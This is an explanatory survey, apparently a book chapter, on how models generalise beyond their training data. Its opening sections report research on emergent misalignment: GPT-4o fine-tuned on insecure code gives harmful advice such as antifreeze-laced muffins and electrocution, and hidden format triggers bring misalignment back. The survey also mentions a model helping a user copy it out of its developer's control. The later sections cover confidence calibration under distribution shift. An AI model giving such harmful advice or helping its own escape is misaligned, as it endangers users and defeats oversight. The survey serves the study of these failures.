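Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each was paired with an answer whose code had a security flaw that nothing in the data pointed out. They then asked the model about unrelated topics. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model sometimes suggested electrocution as a cure for boredom, and it advised a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. The researchers called this phenomenon emergent misalignment.

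To measure misalignment, another language model graded every answer from 0 to 100, once for agreement with human values and once for coherence. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on values and at least 50 on coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe two control datasets from the original experiment:

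| Fine-tuning data | Answers in the data | Misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Almost none |
| Insecure | Code with security flaws | 20% |
| Secure | Sound code for the same requests | Almost none |
| Educational | The flawed code again, but the user asks for it for a legitimate purpose | Almost none |

The 20% is somewhat high because the researchers chose those eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

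### What the fine-tuning data left open

None of the 6,000 examples is about boredom or marriage. A model that writes insecure code and otherwise answers as before would fit the examples just as well as the model Betley and colleagues got. In support of this, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the educational control write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data, without becoming broadly misaligned by default.

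GPT-4o had already learned to answer everyday questions before fine-tuning, so this case differs slightly from a truth table with missing rows. The rows for everyday questions were already filled in, and the fine-tuning examples did not determine whether they should change.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make the general argument that the test loss of a language model does not determine its behaviour. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Let p be the true distribution of texts and q the model's. Apart from a constant, the test loss is the KL divergence between them, which we can write as a sum over all possible beginnings s of a text:

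$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{s}p(s)\;\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\,|\,s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\,|\,s)\bigr)$$

Each term in the test loss is the error in the model's next-token prediction after a prompt s, multiplied by how often s occurs. If s never occurs, its term is zero whatever the model predicts. Two models can therefore both have perfect test loss, even with unlimited data, and continue such a prompt in opposite ways. Reizinger and colleagues call this non-identifiability.

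Reizinger and colleagues give an example in which the training texts are strings like ab, aabb and aaabbb, with equal numbers of a's and b's and no a after a b. The prompt abaa breaks the rule about order, so it never occurs in training, but a model can still make the numbers equal by adding bb. A small transformer completed prompts of this kind with equal numbers 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs, while an untrained one never did. The researchers then trained two more models with an additional loss term, using helpful examples for one and poisoned examples for the other. All three trained models reached the same minimal test loss, but they differed greatly in how often they equalised the numbers on prompts that broke the order rule.

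Few prompts may have a probability of exactly zero, since the web contains a little of almost everything, but a very small probability has nearly the same effect. Suppose one text in a billion contains a certain kind of prompt, and the model gives the right continuation a probability of 0.1% instead of nearly 100%. This adds less than a hundred-millionth to the average loss per text. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For one theoretical model of that ability, they can always construct another distribution whose test loss is as close to the model's as one likes, but which gives the wrong answer once the prompt is long enough.

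Like the proof about missing rows, this shows only that the bad model exists. The transformer's 43.7% and GPT-4o's misaligned answers each came from the model's inductive bias.

### Why training finds the broad change

The insecure-code examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code when asked for code", and a broad one, "be an assistant that harms its users". The broad rule is not obviously simpler. For logic functions, the minimum-degree bias often predicted which solution a network would learn, but nobody has a comparable formula for language models.

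In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for an explanation of the effect. They first reproduced it by fine-tuning the model on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, which produced more misalignment than insecure code did. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, each active on certain kinds of text. They picked out the features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning and tested what happened when they strengthened or weakened them.

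The most influential feature normally activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many personas from its pretraining text. Strengthening a malicious one makes insecure code more likely, which lowers the training loss, but the same persona also affects answers about boredom and marriage.

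On this account, a network that already has a feature for malicious characters from pretraining can express the broad rule with a small adjustment. The rule is short for that network because a rule's length depends on the language used to write it, as the dispute over Kolmogorov complexity showed. A reinforcement learning experiment also fits this account. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, and broad misalignment appeared again, although a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example.

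Soligo, Turner and colleagues directly compared the broad and narrow solutions in a 2026 paper, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the paper as showing that the broad solution is much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that one would lead to a narrower solution. They found no run that fitted the training data as well and was meaningfully better aligned, but their search was limited because they varied only the schedule.

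Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. He had a 14-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned process the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious, and recorded the difference in internal activity. The differences for four unrelated subjects lay largely in the same few directions. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn the task without the broad change.

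### Lost restraint or a new persona

A competing explanation is that fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* both take this view. The latter describes the fine-tuned GPT-4o as a text predictor that returns to its default behaviour once the controls added on top have broken. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this explanation, since models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60), but they note that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

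Two comparisons suggest that the erosion of safety training is not the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o without safety training. This version had little restraint to lose, yet it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. Betley and colleagues compared their model, which was fine-tuned on insecure code, with one fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Quanta Magazine reports that the insecure-code model gave malicious answers to innocuous questions much more often.

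Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that narrow fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to prompts further from that data, and the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer of each network, which makes the correlation look somewhat stronger, but the pattern held across many layers.

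Li and colleagues argue that a real change of persona would affect all prompts alike, and that models instructed to act evil show no such trend with distance. Their evidence about instructed models is weaker. The average correlation is close to zero only because it combines −0.66 for one model with +0.69 for another. More convincingly, they found that rewriting training examples as code, or code as advice, without changing the content could change the amount of misalignment by about half. Anyone defending the persona account would need to explain why the same bad advice causes less misalignment when it appears inside a Python function.

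### Replications and dissent

The effect varies across models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two random seeds each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned on both seeds than their counterparts fine-tuned on secure code.

Checkpoints saved during fine-tuning complicate the claim that the narrow solution, in which a model learns the task without becoming misaligned elsewhere, is hard to find. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code skill by step 8 of about 40 and showed no significant misalignment until later. The seven runs that became misaligned had, on average, learned 93% of the skill first. So training can pass through a nearly narrow solution before reaching the broad one, and stopping early may prevent most of the harm. However, one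 early-stopped model, Qwen3-235B, behaved much like the fully trained version when the researchers used adversarial prompts. It had apparently already changed in ways the ordinary test did not detect.

Fine-tuning on insecure code also causes less misalignment than fine-tuning on bad advice. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They scored each increase in bad behaviour as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average score across datasets and behaviours ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.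 Qwen's low score may not mean that it is robust, because the fine-tuning method was applied to the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers.

Domingues and colleagues also show that the usual eight questions can miss much of the effect of fine-tuning. Averaged over the models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to these questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics also produced none but raised the deception score by 0.31. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

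Other results cast doubt on how stable the phenomenon is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but that most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. Nadaf could not reproduce the contrast between insecure code and the educational control. His models gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version. This failure is important because the original contrast is one of the main reasons for thinking that implied intent matters, but Nadaf's result comes from one fairly small model.

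### Do good values carry over as competence does?

These experiments bear on a dispute about AI safety. Developers train models both to be capable and to behave well, but they can test both only in situations they can set up. Some alignment researchers expect competence to carry over to new situations much more reliably than good values.

The argument starts from the bias towards simplicity. Good reasoning helps with almost any task, so even a badly designed training environment tends to teach some of it. Training rewards good values only if the feedback reflects them accurately, and human feedback has systematic errors. If raters consistently prefer flattery, the simplest rule that fits their ratings may be "write what raters like", and the simplicity bias then favours that rule over honesty.

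Mistakes in a model's abilities also tend to get corrected, because they cause failures the model can detect. If it has learned a wrong formula for converting units, its programs will fail their tests, and it can trace the error. Flattery produces no such signal. A model that flatters may have learned that its developers wanted honesty, but nothing makes it correct its behaviour unless it already has the goal they intended.

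The other side points out that large networks usually generalize better than small ones in practice. The counting argument implies the opposite, since large networks can represent many more functions that fit the training data and fail elsewhere. Accuracy on familiar data also often closely predicts accuracy on new data. On values, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay that takes the risk of misalignment seriously, calls it arguably remarkable how well the ethical decisions of Anthropic's Claude generalize from training on chat and small tasks.

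A bias towards simplicity can also favour good values. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites experiments by Burns and colleagues in which strong models learned from weaker models' labels and corrected some of the mistakes in them. The bias favours the intended rule if that rule is simpler than the teacher's errors. It therefore helps more when the errors are careless and have no simple pattern than when they reflect a steady preference for flattery.

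In experiments on emergent misalignment by Domingues and colleagues, fine-tuning left Llama-3.3-70B with a misalignment score of 0.306, while its average on three capability tests fell by only 1.7 percentage points. Values and competence can evidently change separately. But the training data taught bad behaviour, so the experiments did not test whether good behaviour spreads. In a test of that by Wang and colleagues, narrow good behaviour spread about as readily as narrow bad behaviour. Training the misaligned GPT-4o for 35 steps on secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training it on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%.

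That recovery was measured on ordinary questions, however, and Dubiński and colleagues show how misleading those can be. They mixed insecure code with examples of normal, helpful chat and tested the resulting models on the usual eight questions. Then they asked the same questions with an added instruction to give the answer as a Python string, which resembles the format of the insecure code:

| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned, ordinary format | Misaligned, Python format |
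|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The chat examples plausibly brought ordinary questions inside the support of the fine-tuning data, which then determined how the model answered them. Questions in the Python format remained outside it. In a similar experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. None of its answers to a user bored on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were.

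As with randomly drawn test hospitals, a record of good answers to thousands of ordinary questions limits the rate of misaligned answers only for questions of that kind. Dubiński and colleagues knew which format to try because they knew what was in the training data. Developers who don't know about a flaw in their data would have to find the trigger by luck.

*Broadening the training set for alignment* adds that new situations differ in how far they are from training, and in which direction. A network trained on forks with three to five tines will probably recognize another such fork from a new angle. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much harder to recognize. The essay places most current safety tests near the first case, and likens the second to training a chatbot and then letting it run the world.

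The reply applies to competence as well as values. Taken strictly, it would rule out trusting any model on anything new, and predictions made on that basis would have been poor so far. It also gives no positive reason to expect bad behaviour. It does show that the variety of past successes matters more than their number. The essay therefore proposes training on a wider range of decisions, including whether to help a user copy the model out of its developer's control. The training data would then cover more situations, though only as simulations. If a model failed when it had a real chance to escape control, it could not be tested again.

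## Confidence scores on shifted data: does calibration survive?

If nobody can guarantee that a model will be right in a new domain, each prediction should at least come with an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. A hospital could then rely on the classifier's high-confidence answers and have a radiologist check the low-confidence ones. But the developers can only check these estimates at the hospitals that gave them data.

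### How to compute calibration error

Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence at the source hospitals and 900 of them are right. Confidence and accuracy match, so the calibration error is zero. At the fourth hospital it again gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, but only 600 are right, so the calibration error is 30 percentage points.

Most classifiers state many different levels of confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, therefore sorts n answers into M bins by confidence and averages the gaps. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as

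$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc(B_m) is the share of right answers in bin m and conf(B_m) is the average stated confidence. If the classifier also gave 1,000 answers at 60% confidence at the fourth hospital and 550 were right, the overall error would be (30 + 5)/2, or 17.5 points.

This can happen even if the labelling rule stays the same. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 source scans came from new scanners, where the classifier was right 98% of the time, and 200 came from old scanners, where it was right 58% of the time. It was then right on 784 + 116 = 900 scans. If 950 of the fourth hospital's 1,000 scans come from old scanners, and accuracy on each scanner type is unchanged, the total falls to 49 + 551 = 600. The 90% figure matched the classifier's accuracy on the source mix of scanners, but not its accuracy on either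 type alone.

A low calibration error doesn't make a classifier useful, either. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model is perfectly calibrated if it always assigns each label its overall frequency, yet its output then contains no information about any particular case. Researchers therefore often report the Brier score too, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. For the 1,000 answers given with 90% confidence, the score is 0.09 at the source hospitals and 0.33 at the fourth. Confidence of 60% at the fourth hospital would have reduced it to 0.24.

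### Temperature scaling, ensembles and Bayesian networks

A neural network computes a score for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident, which Guo and colleagues connect to the overconfidence of large networks. Temperature scaling corrects this overconfidence by dividing all the scores by one number T before the softmax. With two classes and scores of 4 and 0, the confidence is 98% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 2. Accuracy stays the same because the highest-scoring answer doesn't change.

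Developers choose the temperature T that best fits some labelled data held out from training. Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network that sorts small photos into 100 classes. They assume the held-out and test data come from the same distribution.

An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained from different random starting weights. If half of them give "pneumonia" a probability of 99% and the other half 1%, the average is 50%. Researchers hope the networks will give similar probabilities where the training data determine the answer and different ones elsewhere.

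A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed weights, and averages its answers over many draws from that distribution. The exact calculation is impractical for large networks, so researchers approximate it. One of the simplest approximations is dropout, which runs the network several times on the same input, switching off random units each time, and averages the results.

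### How calibration decays as the shift grows

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of such methods on shifted data. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test photos in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements, after replacing some of its input categories with random ones. The table gives the calibration error for the median shift and, for the photos, the level that a quarter of the distortions exceeded:

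| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter above | Ad clicks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% | 9.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% | 11.3% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 10.0% |

Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew. Guo and colleagues had used temperature scaling to bring the calibration error of several other networks below 1% on undistorted CIFAR-10 photos, so a good result on familiar data was weak evidence of good calibration under the stronger distortions. On the advertising data, calibration was worse with temperature scaling than with no correction.

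Ensembles held up best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Size alone doesn't explain this, because doubling the width of a single network did not help. But ensembles were still overconfident on inputs from classes absent from the training data. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on the DNA of ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

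The models in an ensemble can also all agree on a wrong answer. In the logic experiments of Ma and colleagues, all five standard transformers trained on two-input parity gave the wrong sign on the missing combination. They started from different random weights but had the same architecture and inductive bias, so their agreement was not evidence that the answer was right.

### Calibration under realistic shifts

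Blurred photos are an artificial shift. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts. The tasks included mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays from two collections, and the tumour images from five Dutch hospitals. The team combined five training methods with ten methods for correcting confidence scores afterwards.

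For single models, the most effective correction was to add irrelevant images when fitting the temperature. The researchers used photos of textures, about a tenth as many as the calibration images, and set the target for each photo to an equal probability for every class. This improved calibration under shift even for medical images, which look nothing like the textures. Ordinary temperature scaling with these extra images did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifted data.

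The improvement often made calibration worse on familiar data, which is hard to avoid with one temperature for all inputs. If a classifier is right 90% of the time at the source hospitals and 60% at the fourth, a confidence of 75% everywhere is off by 15 points at both, and any other figure between 60% and 90% still gives errors that add up to 30 points. The texture images probably help by lowering confidence in general, which is appropriate only when a shift reduces accuracy.

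Roschewitz and colleagues recommend starting from a large pretrained model, which gave better calibration on both familiar and shifted data than training from scratch. Developers who can run an ensemble should apply temperature scaling to each member before averaging and leave out the texture images, which often made ensembles worse. Those who don't want to correct confidence scores after training can use two training penalties that discourage extreme probabilities. For models trained from scratch, the two penalties together gave the lowest uncorrected calibration error under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and halved it on two of them.

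These are useful recommendations, but they rank methods by their results on eight known shifts. They don't limit the calibration error on a ninth.

### Language models

Language models can state their confidence in words, but they tend to overstate it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found them overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so a single correction would not work for all tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) compared 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them unknowable. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random guesser.

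Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer will be right. Probes often keep working on new questions of the same type. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they carried over reasonably well between datasets in one subject, but not consistently between subjects, such as from factual knowledge to mathematics. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that gains from probes did not reliably carry over to programming or factual questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no stable improvement when its confidence signals were transferred between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

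Other results are more encouraging. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026), a probe fitted on trivia questions gave nearly as accurate confidence estimates on other question sets, including one about science. This could still be a small shift, since the trivia and the other questions all ask for facts. *CALIBER* (2026) provides stronger evidence, because its training on mathematics problems improved calibration on general-knowledge and science questions, though clear errors remained.

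A calibration method can still work on shifted data when its guarantee no longer applies. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted a calibration method on mathematics problems in some languages and tested it in others. The calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' own token probabilities. But the paper acknowledges that such a shift voids the method's guarantee, which holds for any distribution but requires the calibration and test data to come from the same one.

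### Growing more confident far from the data

Confidence scores from ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, are provably unreliable far from the training data. The score of each class eventually becomes linear along any ray from the origin. Unless the two highest scores have the same slope, the gap between them keeps growing, and the softmax turns that gap into confidence approaching 100%.

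Suppose there are two classes and the gap is 0.2 times the distance from the origin:

| Distance | Gap between the scores | Confidence | Confidence with T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 55% | 51% |
| 10 | 2 | 88% | 60% |
| 50 | 10 | 99.995% | 88% |
| 250 | 50 | almost exactly 100% | 99.995% |

Temperature scaling only delays the problem, because the network reaches the same confidence five times further out.

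Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as inputs move away from the training data in almost every direction, whether or not the answer is right. Their theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in any of the network's linear regions, which they consider a very weak condition. It covers convolutional and residual networks as well as ordinary ones.

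Adding an ordinary class for "none of these" may not prevent high confidence on inputs far from the training data, because its score would also be linear and any of the original classes could overtake it. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, make the extra score grow faster by computing it from the squares of the network's last internal features, with positive weights.

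For example, suppose a network has a single feature g that equals the distance. The original classes have scores of 0.2g and 0, and the extra class has a score of 0.01g² − 5. At g = 10, the scores are 2, 0 and −4, so the first class has a probability of 88% and the extra class 0.2%. At g = 50, the scores are 10, 0 and 20, and the extra class has a probability of 99.995%. Rashid and colleagues prove that with this construction, no original class can approach 100% confidence as the distance grows. For ReLU networks, under a condition like the one in the earlier theorem, the extra class ends up with the highest probability in almost every direction.

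Both proofs concern inputs of ever larger magnitude. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. A child's X-ray, for example, is a new pattern within the usual range of brightness. Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on a separate collection of outliers to detect unfamiliar inputs closer to the data, but how well this works depends on which outliers the developers choose. Rashid and colleagues also point out that the theorem does not apply to networks with layer normalization, which keeps internal values within bounds. The confidence of these networks can't get arbitrarily close to 100%, but they may still give wrong answers with high confidence.

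Hein and colleagues also show that a different architecture, the radial basis function network, gives low confidence far from the training data. Each unit in this network responds only to inputs near one training example. Far from all the examples, every class score approaches zero, so the predicted class probabilities become nearly equal. With two classes, networks of the two types could therefore fit the same data but give 100% and 50% confidence at the same distant point.

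### Two worlds with the same training data

No architecture can be calibrated in the unseen region under every possible labeling rule, and two rules are enough to prove this. Suppose all the training scans show adults, and consider two worlds that are identical for adults. Every child's scan is labeled 1 in world A and 0 in world B.

The training data are the same in both worlds, so a learner produces the same model. Let p be the probability the model gives to label 1 for a child's scan. The true frequency of label 1 among children is 100% in world A and 0% in world B, so the errors are

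$$|1-p|\ \text{ in world A},\qquad |0-p|=p\ \text{ in world B}$$

The model's errors in worlds A and B add up to 100 points, so at least one of them is 50 points or more. If p is 90%, the model is off by 10 points in world A and 90 points in world B. Only a p of 50% keeps the larger error down to 50 points.

A model could avoid the miscalibration by tossing a coin for each child, answering accordingly and stating 50% confidence. It would be right about half the time in both worlds, so its confidence would be accurate, but its answers would be worthless. If its average confidence is above 50%, it must be overconfident in at least one world. Suppose the model's average confidence in its answers about children is c, and a share a of them is right in world A. The remaining 1 − a are right in world B. The model is overconfident by c − a in one world and by c − (1 − a) in the other. These average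 to c − ½, so a model that claims 90% confidence is overconfident by at least 40 points in one of the worlds, however it chooses its answers.

An exact Bayesian calculation doesn't escape this. By Bayes' rule, the relative probability of the worlds after training is

$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{data})}{P(B\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid A)}{P(\text{data}\mid B)}\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

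because both worlds make the data equally likely. If these are the only possibilities and the learner starts with 80% for world A, it will state 80% for every child after ten adult scans and after ten million. The figure expresses the learner's prior, the probabilities it started with, and a prior is an inductive bias too. In an ordinary network nobody writes the prior down, but the architecture and training method have the same effect.

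A prior can be based on evidence from other cases. If doctors had seen a hundred similar diseases, and the signs in children matched those in adults for 80 of them, 80% would be a sensible estimate of the chance that they match for the next disease. That estimate would be accurate on average over many such diseases, though not for each one, and it assumes that the new disease resembles the earlier ones.

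### Calibrating across several domains

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* gives an example in which a classifier assigns some patients a 90% probability of illness. At one hospital 85% of them are ill, and at another 95%. If each hospital has an equal number of these patients, the classifier looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. But the difference between the hospitals suggests that it relies on something whose link to the illness varies, which may be a spurious feature.

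A model that is calibrated at each source hospital separately is also calibrated on any mixture of those hospitals' patients. For example, if its answers at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time at every source hospital, they are also right 90% of the time on the mixture.

The paper also proves a result that is not limited to mixtures, for linear classifiers with normally distributed features and unlimited data from each domain. If the classifier is calibrated in more than twice as many domains as there are spurious features, it gives those features no weight and is then calibrated in every domain of the same family. With three hospitals, the result covers only one spurious feature. The proof excludes only unusual coincidences between the domains, but it also assumes that there are no hidden variables and that the domain does not affect the label directly.

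Calibration is a stricter test than IRM's practical penalty. In the two-input version of Colored MNIST, the penalty missed two confidence errors because they cancelled out. Calibration is measured separately at each level of confidence, so such errors can't cancel. On Colored MNIST itself, the researchers trained 100 models with each of three methods. Average calibration error in the source domains had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the target domain, compared with −0.59 for the IRM penalty. Developers could use calibration error in the source domains to choose between models without any data from the target.

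The researchers also tried to improve ordinary models on real images. They either adjusted the output probabilities after training or fine-tuned the last layers with a penalty for miscalibration in each source domain:

| Treatment | Accuracy on tumour images, new hospital | Accuracy on satellite images, worst new region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 32.6% |
| Adjusted on pooled data | 71.2% | 33.1% |
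| Adjusted for the worst source domain | 71.2% | 37.2% |
| Fine-tuned with the penalty | 75.8% | 44.2% |

The gains are large, but the tumour result comes from one new hospital and four training runs, and the untreated models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points between runs. The table shows accuracy but not how well the models' confidence matched it at the new hospital.

Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, measured that directly. They first find the best temperature for each source domain. Then they fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the network's internal features, so that each new input gets its own. If old scanners need a higher temperature and their images are recognizable, a hospital with mostly old scanners will automatically get lower confidence. The table gives the average calibration error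 in new domains for one type of network:

| Images | Uncorrected | One temperature | A temperature for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted photos | 6.9% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Cells, from new experiments | 26.2% | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| Landmarks, from new users | 11.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% |

The method had the lowest average error for every network tested, although it did slightly worse than a single temperature in some domains. For the distorted photos, the new domains were also quite close to the old ones, because the method learned from undistorted photos and from distortions at the weakest and strongest levels, and the test used the levels in between.

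Yu and colleagues prove a bound that shows why this matters. Let the error of a calibration method be the average difference between its stated confidence and that of the best method available for the domain. Then, with high probability,

$$\text{error in the new domain}\;\le\;\text{average error in the old domains}+\tfrac12\,d+\lambda+\text{sampling error}$$

The average can weight the old domains in any proportions, and the bound uses the mixture that best matches the new domain. The distance d measures how far the new domain's inputs are from that mixture. The term λ is small only if one calibration method can work well on both the mixture and the new domain. Like the bound tested on DomainBed, this one contains terms that developers cannot calculate without data from the new domain.

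The remedy therefore requires the new domain to resemble a mixture of the old ones, both in its inputs and in how confidence relates to accuracy. Roschewitz and colleagues call it highly impractical to require several domains that reliably capture the shifts a model will encounter. The assumption may be reasonable for a company with data from dozens of varied hospitals. But if those hospitals treat only adults, a calibration temperature predicted for a child's scan is itself an extrapolation.

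## Classifiers that may decline to answer: guarantees for any test domain

A calibrated model still labels every input. If a classifier may refuse some inputs, researchers can prove bounds that hold for every target domain, including one full of inputs that the sources never produce. The proofs require no assumption about which inputs the target will contain, but they do require one about the true labelling rule.

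### Answering only where all fitting rules agree

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. In the training data, every input up to 0.48 is labeled 0 and every input from 0.52 up is labeled 1. A cautious learner finds all the functions in its hypothesis class that fit these data, answers where they all agree, and abstains elsewhere.

If the true rule is a single threshold, its cut-off lies somewhere between 0.48 and 0.52. The input 5 is far outside the training data but above every possible cut-off, so the learner can safely label it 1. If the true rule may be an interval, with label 1 inside and 0 outside, its right end could be anywhere from 1 upwards. The input 5 is outside an interval that ends at 2 but inside one that ends at 10, so the learner must abstain.

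| New input | True rule is a threshold | True rule is an interval | True rule could be anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | abstain |
| 0.5 | abstain | abstain | abstain |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | abstain |
| 5 | 1 | abstain | abstain |

Every column uses the same data but a different assumption. With intervals, the learner can still answer at −3, because an interval that contained both −3 and 0.52 would also contain the inputs labelled 0. With no assumption, it can answer only for inputs in the training data, just as it couldn't fill in the missing rows of a truth table.

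If the true rule is in the class and the labels contain no mistakes, this learner never gives a wrong answer in any domain. The true rule is one of the functions that fit the data, so when all of those functions agree, their answer is correct. But the learner may rarely answer. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1990 result by Kivinen that a learner that must never be wrong can need exponentially many examples to be useful, even when the true rule is a rectangle and the target is the same as the source.

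### A bounded error rate in any domain

Goldwasser and colleagues allow a few errors in exchange for fewer refusals. Their learner receives n labelled examples from the source and n unlabelled inputs from the target. They call this PQ learning, after the letters they use for the two distributions. Their algorithm, Rejectron, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier h on the source examples.
2. Among the functions in the class that agree with h on every source example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most target inputs not yet refused.
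3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the target inputs, refuse every input where they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

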